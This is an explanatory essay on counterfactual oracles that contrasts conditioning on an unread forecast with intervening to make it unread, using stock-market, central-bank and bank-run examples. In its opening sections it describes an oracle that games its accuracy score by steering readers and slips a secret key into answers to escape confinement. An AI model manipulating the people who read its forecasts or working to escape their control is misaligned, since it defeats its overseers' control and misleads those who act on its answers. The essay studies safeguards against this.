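# Conditioning on a Forecast Going Unread versus Intervening to Make It Unread

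## Counterfactual oracles and the two readings of "unread"

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Its designers intend this restriction as a safety measure, but people act on answers, so an oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts could earn more reward by steering its readers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) proposed the counterfactual oracle to address this problem. Later papers usually credit the design to Armstrong and O'Rorke. Operators score a counterfactual oracle only when nobody who could act on its answer sees the answer. The aim is to have it forecast what will happen if nobody reads the forecast.

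That last phrase has two readings. In the first, the oracle forecasts what happens on the occasions when its answer does go unread, which may be unusual ones. In the second, it forecasts what would happen on the present occasion if something from outside kept everyone from reading the answer without otherwise changing the situation. The two forecasts are often the same, so it is easy to write down one while describing the other.

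Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system that its developers would train so that the effects of releasing an answer never count as reward. As in earlier work on counterfactual oracles, the goal is to get forecasts from a system with no stake in their effects.

### Forecasts that move what they forecast

Suppose investors trust an oracle and ask it about the stock market. They buy if it forecasts a rise and sell if it forecasts a fall, and their trades move prices in the forecast direction. Either forecast is therefore self-fulfilling, meaning that it comes true because somebody announced it. Rubi and Johannes use this case in *underspecification of oracle ai* to show that several answers to a question can be accurate, so asking for an accurate answer doesn't always determine which one the oracle gives.

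Announcing a forecast can also make it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic in which no forecast that could be published is accurate. If the forecast puts the chance of many infections above one half, policy makers impose social distancing, which keeps infections low. If the forecast is one half or lower, they do nothing and infections are many.

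Social scientists argued about this long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, traces the dispute from Morgenstern in 1928 through Merton and Popper, some of whom doubted that anyone could publicly predict social events. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, replied in 1954 with a fixed-point theorem, which shows that if the world's response varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast remains correct after publication. The theorem doesn't apply to the Covid example because the policy response jumps at one half. Machine-learning researchers now study the same phenomenon as performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines to include both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions.

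To see why scoring makes matters worse, one needs the idea of a proper scoring rule. This is a reward for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true expectation. Squared error is the familiar case. Let F be the outcome, a number that the world will reveal later, and o the answer. The reward is −(F − o)², so a perfect answer earns zero and every miss costs something. Writing 𝔼 for expectation, the expected cost splits into two parts:

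𝔼[(F − o)²] = Var(F) + (𝔼(F) − o)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, the variance of F, but it can make the second term zero by answering o = 𝔼(F), so its best strategy is to report its expectation honestly.

The argument holds the distribution of F still while o varies. When readers respond to o, both terms move with it, and a forecaster can now cut its expected cost by making the world less uncertain. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast, and an announced probability p produces an actual probability of

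p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the oracle announces a 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 probability of a run, that becomes the true probability. For a yes-or-no event, an accurate forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.24 at 0.6. An oracle that maximises its score therefore has a reason to avoid 0.6, where the outcome is most uncertain, but is indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9, even though a run is unlikely at one and likely at the other. It can score better still by making an inaccurate forecast. If it announces that a run is certain, depositors make a run 94.6% likely, and the expected squared error falls to 0.054, the lowest for any announcement in this example.

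So scoring forecasts on accuracy favours influencing the outcome, and self-fulfilling forecasts are only the best-known way of doing this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one self-fulfilling forecast exists and some other report scores higher. This doesn't prove that a given system will influence outcomes to raise its score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists ways in which one might. For instance, a model might search over candidate predictions and pick the one with the best expected score, or it might learn from historical data and then be used in a setting where it has information that its predictions have effects.

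### The erasure design

Armstrong makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that some argument would persuade its operator, Alice, to let it out of confinement. He then recasts the problem in cryptographic terms. The oracle holds a secret key, an eavesdropper called Eve sees whatever Alice sees, and the oracle gets the maximum reward if Eve learns the key. Alice wants useful answers, but the oracle would slip the key into them if doing so increased its reward.

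His solution is to arrange that it never pays. An episode, meaning one question together with its reward, runs like this:

1. Alice specifies F, say the price of a share on a given date, fully enough for an automatic system to find its value later.
2. The oracle produces its answer o, which stays inside the box for the moment.
3. An erasure event E, to which Armstrong gives a low probability, either happens or does not.
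4. If E does not happen, the oracle gets a reward of zero at once and its episode ends. Only then does Alice read o.
5. If E happens, nobody sees o. An internal system keeps a copy, waits until a source fixed in advance supplies the value of F, and pays the oracle according to a proper scoring rule S.

In symbols the reward is

R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Every answer that a human being reads has earned exactly nothing, whatever it contained.

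The best answer follows in two steps. Since the reward is zero without erasure, its expected value is P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E]. The factor P(E) does not depend on the answer, so it shrinks the reward without changing which answer is best. What remains is an ordinary scoring problem confined to the erasure cases. With squared error, the expected reward is

−P(E) × [Var(F | E) + (𝔼(F | E) − o)²].

Nobody has seen o in those cases, so neither the variance nor the expectation responds to it, and the honest argument from before works again. The oracle does best with

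o = 𝔼(F | E).

If F is a yes-or-no event, 𝔼(F | E) is its probability given erasure. Armstrong states the result for a wider family of rules, S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is any strictly convex differentiable function. The right-hand side is the height at F of the tangent to g at o. Averaging over F given erasure gives the tangent's height at 𝔼(F | E). A tangent to a convex curve never rises above it, so the oracle maximizes its expected score by choosing o = 𝔼(F | E), which makes the tangent touch the curve at that point. Taking g(o) = o² recovers squared error, up to a term in F² that the oracle cannot influence.

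The design depends on some easily overlooked conditions, including that the oracle cares about only one episode at a time. In the discussion under *Oracle paper*, the forum post that announced the work, a commenter objected that an oracle could put the key in every answer and wait, since Alice would eventually read one. Armstrong replied that the episode is over before she reads, and that the people who define the reward can define it episode by episode. A trained system still might not respect that boundary, and someone asked him in reply whether he was just assuming that the AI would "play nice".

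Another condition concerns Alice. If an answer vanishes and she immediately asks again, she will probably get to read the second answer, and F will then unfold in a world that contains a forecast after all. Armstrong therefore requires her to wait until the question has resolved, because her behaviour after an erasure fixes what the oracle predicts on all the other occasions. (He also trained a small neural network in this manner on the profits of 26 invented companies.)

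### "Given that" and "had it"

The target 𝔼(F | E) is a conditional expectation, the average of F over the cases in which erasure happens. Armstrong describes it accurately in one place, as the expectation of F "given that its output is never read". But he introduces the design as a way to answer questions about "what would have happened, had its answer not been read". This wording is counterfactual and may describe a different quantity. In the forum discussion he also calls the scenario with erased answers "the counterfactual world that determines all its answers".

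Armstrong shifts between the two readings in the same way in a later paper, *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019). There he drops the reward and has a sequence predictor receive a special message whenever an erasure takes place. The predictor must give the best forecast of the next observation conditional on the history with that message added, but he explains the forecast as what the observation would have been "had we not seen" it. Other authors have repeated the ambiguity. Heitzig, for example, paraphrases the simplest counterfactual question as assuming that "the answer is deleted, or has no effect on the world". Deletion is an event, so one can ask what else tends to be true when it occurs, whereas having no effect is an assumption about what causes what.

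Whether this matters depends on what causes erasures. Suppose most erasures happen during power cuts, which also close the stock exchange. Then 𝔼(F | E) mostly describes occasions when the exchange is closed. It would be a poor guide to what prices would have done today, with the power on, if Alice had simply not read the answer.

The paper does not assume that E is independent of background circumstances, which would rule this out. Armstrong requires that E have low probability, and he claims that 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) for every answer o. That equation excludes any influence of the answer on the outcome once nobody can read it, but it does not exclude the influence of power cuts. Armstrong very likely had a random device in mind, and Rubi and Johannes describe the scheme as hiding a small, randomly selected share of predictions. Random selection does solve the problem, for reasons that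 need their own derivation, but it is an additional assumption. It does not follow from low probability, because rare events are often rare precisely because they need unusual circumstances.

### Seeing and doing

The distinction here is between observing that something is so and making it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* illustrates it with a barometer, an example from Jeffrey (1969). When air pressure over a region drops, the mercury in the barometer falls, and a storm soon follows. Someone who sees a low reading therefore has good reason to expect a storm. If they instead force the mercury down by tampering with the instrument, the low reading is no longer evidence about the pressure and gives them no reason to expect a storm. Statisticians call this confounding, because the pressure is a common cause of the reading and the storm. It makes one evidence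 about the other although neither causes the other.

Philosophers know the contrast from a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives as follows:

- If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did.
- If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have.

Almost everyone accepts the first. Kennedy was killed, so if the killer was not Oswald it was another person. The second is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald seems to have acted alone, and without him Kennedy would have left Dallas alive. Both sentences begin by supposing that Oswald did not do it. What differs is the facts that the reader carries along. In the indicative sentence one keeps the known death and revises one's opinion about who was in Dallas with a rifle. In the subjunctive sentence one keeps the absence of a second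 gunman, removes Oswald's shot, and lets the death go. (The usual attribution of the pair to Adams is slightly off. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, he contrasted two sentences about whether Kennedy would be alive, and he called conditionals justified or unjustified, since he denied that they could be true or false.)

The oracle's question can be asked in the same two ways. If we ask, "If nobody read the answer, what did the price do?", the oracle can infer what sort of day it must have been from the fact that nobody read the answer. Asking "If nobody had read the answer, what would the price have done?" instead keeps the day the same and changes only whether anyone read the answer.

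The parallel is imperfect in one respect, because the two cases belong on different levels of the ladder of causation described by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *CoBe*, by Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues, places the subjunctive Oswald sentence on the third and highest level, since interpreting it means starting from a known outcome and undoing one of the events that led to it. An oracle that forecasts in advance has no known outcome to start from, so it needs only the middle level, which concerns the effects of interventions.

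Language models also confuse conditioning with intervening. Raghavan and colleagues asked them to rewrite short texts as if one event had gone differently. In one text, Professor Vance notices that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the drive to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. Asked to rewrite the evening with the music on, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave him a clear sky, which is like predicting fair weather from a barometer that somebody has forced high. Frontier models averaged 53.94% on the benchmark. Editing stories differs from forecasting prices, so the figure does not measure how an oracle would behave, but it suggests that a model asked a counterfactual question will not reliably answer it as one.

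### A graph with three nodes

Pearl's notation separates the two readings on the page. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. Three nodes are enough here. U is the background, meaning circumstances that the answer does not cause. N is the unread event: nobody reads the answer, for whatever reason. Armstrong's erasure E is the designed case of N, and a power cut or a forgetful operator could produce N as well. F is the outcome. The arrows are

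U → N,  U → F,  N → F.

The arrow from N to F represents the effects of reading, such as investors buying. The erasure paper doesn't mention the arrow from U to N. Because U has arrows to both N and F, it plays the role of air pressure, and N can be evidence about F beyond any effect N has on F. The answer o needs no node of its own because it can affect F only if somebody reads it.

Each variable that has parents in the graph gets its value from them by a rule. Conditioning on N keeps all the rules and considers only the cases where N occurred, which gives the conditional forecast, P(F | N). Intervening, written do(N), replaces the rule that normally determines whether anyone reads the answer with the fixed value "unread". This deletes the arrow from U to N and gives the interventional forecast, P(F | do(N)). *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) gives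 the standard definition, in which every other rule and the background state stay the same, and any variable that the intervention cannot reach along the arrows keeps its value. The intervention does not have to be carried out by a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, any suitably exogenous causal process qualifies, which here means one that originates outside the system under study.

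Unusual behaviour after an erasure does not by itself distinguish the two forecasts. When a commenter suggested that the oracle should also assume the erasure of all its future answers, Armstrong worried that this would mean forecasting a very frustrated Alice. Her frustration is an effect of the missing answers, and do(N) leaves the arrow from N to F intact, so it belongs in both forecasts. The power cut is a cause of N, so only the conditional forecast gives it a higher probability than usual.

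One can also apply the do notation to the content of the answer. Heitzig does so in a footnote, for an oracle that models its own report as a product of its parameters, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* uses it to define targets that no published forecast can shift. Armstrong's equation 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E) settles the issue of content for erased answers, since the expected value of F given erasure doesn't depend on the answer o. It doesn't settle whether an oracle forecasting F on the supposition that nobody reads its answer should report P(F | N), the chance of F among the cases where the answer goes unread, or P(F | do(N)), the chance of F if something made the answer unread and left the background unchanged.

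## Conditioning on the answer having gone unread

An oracle that reports the conditional forecast, P(F | N), uses the fact that nobody read its answer as evidence about what else was going on, including earlier events. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, treat language models as systems that predict what goes with a given observation. Given that somebody will dig up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, such a model should predict that the treasure was already in the ground yesterday. They call this back inference. The model infers which hidden states of the world would most likely have produced the observation, and predicts from those. The oracle can likewise infer what caused its answer to go unread.

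In symbols, with u standing for a possible state of the background U,

P(F | N) = Σ_u P(F | N, u) P(u | N),

where Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

P(u | N) = P(N | u) P(u) / P(N).

The sum averages the chance of the outcome over the possible backgrounds. Each background gets more weight than usual if it makes an unread answer more likely than usual, and less weight if it makes an unread answer less likely.

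### A central bank's daily forecast

Suppose an oracle gives a central bank a forecast every morning of the probability that the stock market will fall sharply that day. Some days are crises and the rest are calm, and the oracle cannot tell in advance which a given day will be. The bank's staff nearly always read the forecast, but in a crisis they are often too busy. When they do read it, the bank takes steps to steady the market, which makes a sharp fall less likely.

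| | Crisis | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of such a day | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Probability that the forecast goes unread | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Probability of a fall if nobody reads the forecast | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a fall if the bank reads it | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The probability that a forecast goes unread is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00299. Crises contribute 0.002 of that, so

P(crisis | N) = 0.002 / 0.00299 ≈ 0.669.

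Averaging the third row of the table with these weights gives the conditional forecast:

P(F | N) ≈ 0.9 × 0.669 + 0.1 × 0.331 ≈ 0.635.

The last row plays no part, because it describes days when somebody reads the answer.

Out of 100,000 days, 1,000 are crises and 99,000 are calm. The forecast goes unread on 200 of the crisis days and 99 of the calm ones. The market falls on 180 of those 200 days and on about 10 of the 99, so it falls on about 190 of the 299 unread days, a proportion of about 0.64. If crises were as common among unread days as among all days, the proportion would be 0.108, which is the interventional forecast.

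The size of the gap can seem suspicious, given that 99% of days are calm. Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* describes conditioning as a transfer of probability between possible worlds, which helps to explain the gap. Conditioning on N rules out every world in which somebody reads the forecast and redistributes their probability among the remaining worlds, in proportion to what each already had. Calm days on which the bank reads its forecast initially hold almost 99% of the probability. Two thirds of that moves to crisis days, because they already held two thirds of the surviving probability. The transfer doesn't depend on whether a surviving world resembles the one that lost its probability.

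As with the barometer, the inference fails when somebody deliberately causes the observation. A bank official who overlooked this would conclude that leaving today's forecast unopened raises the chance of a crisis from 1% to 67%. It is correct to infer a 67% chance of a crisis from an unread forecast, but that is not a reason to open one.

How much the oracle updates also depends on what it already knows. If a crisis were visible when it made the forecast, it would learn little from the forecast later going unread. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that observes Evan Hubinger moving out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model that knows little about him might guess that he is going home to his family. A model that knows he grew up there might infer an earthquake, because earthquakes are hard to foresee even for a very good predictor. Extra knowledge can therefore make the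 inferred explanation more dramatic by ruling out ordinary ones. In the bank's case, suppose that reassuring news overnight has cut the chance of a crisis to 1 in 1,000. Conditioning on nobody reading the forecast still raises that chance to 0.167 and gives a forecast of 0.233. Without the inference about a crisis, the probability of a fall that day with nobody reading would be about 0.101.

### Why answers go unread

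As in the example, emergencies bias the forecast towards trouble because the people who deal with them are the ones who would have read the answer. Some evidence suggests that bad markets also put readers off because some people avoid bad news. In *Financial Attention*, Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues studied investors' daily account logins and found that they fell by 9.5% after market declines. Investors also paid less attention when the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, was high. A Columbia Business School summary of the research compares some of these investors to ostriches, but adds that attention rises when the news media report on the stock market, so a well-publicised crash might bring readers back.

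Inattention on this scale would barely change the bank's forecast. If a reader opens it on half of ordinary days and is 9.5% less likely to do so in a crisis, the chance that it goes unread rises only from 0.5 to 0.5475. With the bank's other numbers, the conditional forecast is then 0.109. It would reach 0.635 only if the reader almost never missed a forecast except in a crisis.

Technical failures can bias the forecast in either direction or not at all. If the server tends to break down under heavy trading, an unread forecast is evidence of a turbulent day. If the forecast goes unread because of a power cut that also closes the stock exchange, it is evidence that prices could not move that day. If a disk fails from old age, the market forecast should not change, because the failure is unrelated to the market.

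Sabotage usually biases the forecast towards whatever outcome the saboteur wants. Suppose a trader who has bet on a fall can stop the forecast from reaching the bank. In a crisis, this raises the probability of a fall from 0.5 to 0.9, but on a calm day only from 0.05 to 0.1. A trader who can tell the two apart will therefore save the sabotage for crises, when it raises the probability by eight times as much. An unread forecast then becomes evidence of both a crisis and a person trying to make things worse.

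A dull question tends to have the opposite effect. Plenty of expert work goes unread because it doesn't interest people. Doemeland and Trevino's *Which World Bank Reports Are Widely Read?* found that more than 31% of the policy reports it examined had never been downloaded. Expensive reports covering several sectors, and reports on middle-income countries with large populations, tended to get more downloads. The study covered only certain technical, country-specific and sector-specific reports, as the World Bank's *Of report downloads and impact* cautioned. If the topic alone makes a question dull, the oracle can see that from the question, so it learns nothing more from N. But interest in the same question can vary from day to day. If the bank's staff skipped the forecast only when markets looked calm, and never in a crisis, the conditional forecast would be 0.1, barely below 0.108, because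 nearly all days are calm. In this example, conditioning can exaggerate the danger far more than it can understate it.

Users may ignore an answer because of what it says, which raises a different problem. U was supposed to contain only circumstances that the answer doesn't cause, but now the answer helps determine whether anyone reads it. Suppose the bank's staff can see from the subject line whether the forecast is above or below one half, but act only on forecasts they open. They treat high forecasts as in the original example, but skip low ones on a further 5% of calm days. Among days when a high forecast goes unread, the probability of a fall is 0.635, so a forecast of 0.635 is accurate. Calm days are much more common among days when a low forecast goes unread, so the probability of a fall is only 0.130, and a forecast of 0.130 is also accurate. The oracle therefore has two correct answers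 to choose from, even though nobody read either one before acting.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a general condition for avoiding this. If we know only which variables affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every connection between forecast and outcome. One way to do this is to condition on a variable that transmits all of the forecast's influence and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Here, the kind of day affects both whether the forecast goes unread and the outcome. This isn't a problem as long as the answer doesn't affect whether people read it, because the answer is then unrelated to what happens on unread days. But if the subject line influences the staff, both the answer and the crisis help explain why nobody opened the forecast. The answer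 is then informative about the crisis on unread days, so the target changes with the answer.

### Rare events and unusual ones

In the original example unread forecasts are rare, and it is tempting to blame the distortion on that. Bayes' rule in its odds form shows why this is wrong:

P(crisis | N) / P(calm | N) = [P(N | crisis) / P(N | calm)] × [P(crisis) / P(calm)].

The middle bracket is 0.2/0.001 = 200 and the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are about 2 to 1. For given prior odds, the result depends only on how many times more likely a forecast is to go unread in a crisis than on a calm day, not on how often forecasts go unread overall. Some variations on the example show this.

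| Variation | Unread in a crisis | Unread on a calm day | Share of all days unread | P(crisis \| N) | P(F \| N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.30% | 0.669 | 0.635 |
| Unread forecasts 100 times rarer on both kinds of day | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 0.003% | 0.669 | 0.635 |
| Ten times fewer missed on calm days | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.21% | 0.953 | 0.862 |
| Staff skip a further 5% of calm days | 0.2 | 0.051 | 5.2% | 0.038 | 0.130 |

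Making unread forecasts a hundred times rarer doesn't change the conditional forecast if the ratio stays the same. The third row is more awkward for anyone running the bank, because greater diligence on calm days moves the conditional forecast further from an ordinary day. It removes most of the innocent explanations for an unread forecast, leaving mostly emergencies. Careless staff, in the last row, bring the conditional forecast closer to an ordinary day.

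Rarity does matter in one way, which is that it limits how large the distortion can be. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

P(u | N) / P(u) = P(N | u) / P(N) ≤ 1 / P(N),

because P(N | u) cannot exceed 1. If forecasts went unread on half of all days, supposing N could at most double the probability of a crisis, from 0.01 to 0.02, and the conditional forecast could not exceed 0.116. At the bank's rate of 0.00299 the limit is a factor of about 334, and the actual factor is 67. So a rare event leaves room for a large distortion, but something else has to produce it. The background must affect whether anyone reads the answer, and it must also affect the outcome. If staff missed forecasts mainly when it snowed, and snow had no bearing on share prices, the unread days would be unusually snowy and the forecast would be none the worse.

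Operators can use a random device to make an event as rare as they like without tying it to unusual circumstances. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes erasure as just the random selection of an episode for training. The oracle can't infer from such an erasure whether there is a crisis.

The difference grows when more than one answer has to go unread. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, extend the ban on asking again after an erasure to cover a second oracle. They point out that the operator wants the expectation given that both answers are erased, 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂). When erasures are random, this condition is rarer but otherwise harmless. Suppose instead that the bank has two oracles and its staff miss each forecast with the probabilities in the original example, independently given the kind of day.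 The ratio of 200 applies twice, giving 40,000. The probability of a crisis given two unread forecasts is then 0.998, and the conditional forecast, which was meant to describe a world free of the oracles' influence, rises to 0.898.

### The case for the conditional forecast

The 0.635 figure is still a valid answer to a question about days that occur. The bank can check it by recording whether the market fell on about 63.5% of the days when nobody read the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* distinguishes a forecast's correctness under conditions that can occur from its correctness under conditions that have probability zero. Events can test only the first kind. The conditional forecast is testable as long as the bank sometimes leaves a forecast unread. If the bank read every forecast, P(N) would be zero, Bayes' rule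 would require dividing by zero, and there would be no unread days to record.

Checking would be slow, since the bank misses only about one forecast a year. An operator who arranges the erasures can get data faster, as Armstrong and O'Rourke did when they trained a small network on the profits of invented companies. Publishing a prediction changed the result. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 when the network's prediction of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero on the erased predictions but not on the published ones, which shows that a system can learn to forecast unread cases from unread cases alone. Nothing in the experiment made erasure more likely for one level of profit than another, so conditioning and intervening gave the same target, and the result gives no reason to prefer conditioning.

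Another advantage of conditioning is that one can estimate P(F | N) from a record of unread days, without knowing why the staff missed those forecasts. Pearl shows how to compute the effects of an intervention from ordinary probabilities, but his method also needs a diagram of which variables influence which. If the bank leaves the crisis out of its diagram, it will get the interventional forecast wrong, but the conditional forecast will be unaffected.

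The conditional forecast is exactly right for someone like an auditor who learns that nobody opened yesterday's forecast and has heard nothing else about the day. She should put the probability of a crisis at 0.669 and of a fall at 0.635, and she would lose money on average if she offered bets on a fall at 0.108. If she then heard that the day had been calm, she should lower her probability of a fall to 0.1. Her evidence is a little weaker than N itself if all she has is a log with no entry for that morning. If the log tends to fail in crises, some mornings with no entry will be ones when the bank read the forecast and acted. Hubinger and colleagues note the same limitation in predictive models, which can condition on what they observe but not directly on the facts behind it.

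Unlike the auditor, the official who opens this morning's forecast has no unread forecast from which to infer a crisis. As Heitzig notes, the supposition that nobody learns the answer is plainly false for someone who has just read it. Bengio and colleagues avoid a related inference by having their predictor treat its released predictions as interventions, so that it doesn't use them as evidence about what led to them.

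## Intervening so that nobody reads the answer

The bank official about to open this morning's forecast wants to know what the market would do today if she and her colleagues left it unread. The interventional forecast, P(F | do(N)), answers that question. It averages the same chances of a fall as the conditional forecast, but weights each background by how common it is on all days, where the conditional forecast uses only unread days:

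P(F | do(N)) = Σ_u P(F | N, u) P(u).

With the central bank's numbers this gives

P(F | do(N)) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108,

against 0.635 for the conditional forecast. To check the figure, imagine that somebody hides the forecast on every one of 100,000 days. There are still 1,000 crises and 99,000 calm days, because hiding a forecast in the morning doesn't start a crisis. The market falls on 900 of the crisis days and 9,900 of the calm ones, which makes 10,800 falls.

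Neither P(N | u) nor P(N) appears in the formula, so the interventional forecast doesn't depend on how diligent the staff are. Changing how often they miss a forecast gave conditional forecasts from 0.130 to 0.862, but the interventional forecast is 0.108 in every case.

### Why beliefs about the past stay put

An unread forecast is evidence of a crisis only because of the arrow from U to N. Since do(N) deletes that arrow, a crisis keeps its prior probability of 0.01. An overloaded server and sabotage by the trader also keep their prior probabilities.

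*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) illustrates this with the smoking lesion problem, a standard case in which a lesion disposes people to smoke and also gives them cancer. If something outside the model settles whether a person smokes, only the effects of smoking can change. The lesion isn't one of those effects, so whether the person has it stays the same. For this reason von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2023), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, call interventions purely "forward-tracking". Some future events also stay the same under an intervention. For example, do(N) doesn't change next week's weather, because the weather doesn't depend on whether the bank reads a forecast.

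The formula gives this stability only if we know P(F | N, u) for every background that can occur, including those in which people hardly ever miss an answer. Calm days carry 99% of the weight in the bank's forecast, yet the bank leaves a forecast unread on a calm day only about once in three years. If it never did, it would have no records of how calm markets behave without a reader, and it would have to get the figure of 0.1 from theory or from years before it had an oracle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises a related difficulty for AI predictors. It proposes asking them about futures in which their output has no influence, but warns that if the supposition contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any number could look valid.

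### Erasing the answer, replacing it, or removing the oracle

The notation do(N) does not specify how anyone would bring N about. The bank's figures of 0.9 and 0.1 come from days when the staff overlooked a forecast they could have read. Staff may behave differently if they look for the forecast and find a blank screen, or if the bank never had an oracle. Proposals for counterfactual oracles often move between such cases without distinguishing them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, for instance, gives immediate deletion of the output and a predefined mitigating action as two examples of output without influence, although people could respond to them differently.

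When a mechanism erases the answer before anyone reads it, people may notice that it is missing. Suppose a blank screen alarms the bank's staff so much that they steady the market just as they would after reading a forecast. The probability of a fall is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0545, about half of 0.108, even though nobody read the answer.

Staff with a blank screen might also turn to a second oracle, which the rule from Armstrong and O'Rourke forbids. If the first oracle can anticipate that they will, it should forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. To put numbers on this, suppose the bank turns to a second oracle whenever it loses the first forecast, and its staff miss the second forecast as often as they used to miss the first. Writing N₁ and N₂ for the two forecasts going unread,

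P(F | do(N₁)) = 0.01 × (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.99 × (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.055.

The market falls exactly this often when the bank uses one oracle in the ordinary way, so hiding the first forecast achieves nothing. The bank needs P(F | do(N₁, N₂)), which is again 0.108. Intervening has a clear advantage over conditioning here, because supposing that two forecasts go unread instead of one does not make a crisis more probable.

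The rule is hard to keep. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to rephrase a question and ask it again after an erasure, because they want all their questions answered. Operators also can't stop other organisations from asking. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other one. The only stable pairs of forecasts are then self-fulfilling, which the design was supposed to avoid.

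The bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues shows how this could happen. Suppose two oracles take turns forecasting the chance of a run, each assuming that depositors have seen only the other's latest forecast. If the first forecast is 0.5, the next two are 0.476 and about 0.446, and the forecasts continue to fall towards 0.1. If the first is 0.7, the next is 0.718, and the forecasts rise towards 0.9. Neither oracle accounts for its own influence, yet the starting point determines whether they end up predicting a run.

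**Replacing the message with a fixed default.** The intervention sets the answer to some o₀ that the operators chose in advance, so the target becomes P(F | do(o = o₀)). People still read something, so N doesn't occur. Rubi and Johannes suggest a version in which a simpler oracle with fixed outputs replaces the real one, because users without an oracle will look for a substitute.

A default gives the oracle a single target that its own report cannot change, but that target depends on which default is chosen. If depositors always saw a forecast of 0.2, the chance of a run would be 0.158, and if they always saw 0.7, it would be 0.718. Whoever chooses the default therefore has considerable control over the forecast, and Rubi and Johannes warn against letting the oracle influence that choice.

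Even a default with no number in it can affect what happens. Bengio and colleagues include such a default in their design, where a layer of software around the predictor releases a fixed "noprediction" symbol in place of a probability if the predictor estimates that giving the answer would raise the log-odds of some harm, compared with abstaining, by more than a set threshold. In an example from Heitzig, a startup's chance of success depends on what an oracle tells its founder and her investors. The chance is 0.4 if the oracle declines to answer, but about 0.31 if it announces 0.4. So a forecast that is correct when the oracle gives no answer can be wrong when the oracle announces it.

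Rubi and Johannes argue that removing an oracle from the world invites people to build another, though it looks like the cleanest way to eliminate the oracle's influence. An oracle that receives an important question has strong evidence that people want it answered. If it supposes that it doesn't exist, it should predict that those people will build a new counterfactual oracle and ask that one. The new oracle would reason the same way about its own absence, as would each one after it, until the forecasts settle on a self-fulfilling one.

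One could instead suppose that nobody can build an oracle. Rubi and Johannes reply that such a world may be too different from ours to be informative. They say people there might still produce useful research on aligning AI, but would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of artificial general intelligence. They also find it hard to define an oracle, since ordinary trading software and even human forecasters can set off self-fulfilling prophecies. And nobody can train a system on outcomes from a world where oracles are impossible. A commenter on their post suggested supposing that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions, so people would have no reason to build a replacement. This extends do(N₁, N₂) to every oracle and changes less of the world than abolishing oracles would.

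The timing of the removal also matters. Erasing this morning's answer cannot affect whether today is a crisis, but taking away the oracle ten years ago could, because a decade of forecasts may have helped the bank prevent crises. If crises were three times as common in a world that never had the oracle, the probability of a fall would be 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.124. The higher crisis rate is an effect of the earlier intervention, not an inference from an unread answer. Removing the oracle years ago is therefore the wrong comparison for someone who wants to know what today's forecast will do to today's market. Erasing today's answer comes closest to the right one, provided the blank screen itself doesn't provoke a response.

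### Twin networks and planning worlds

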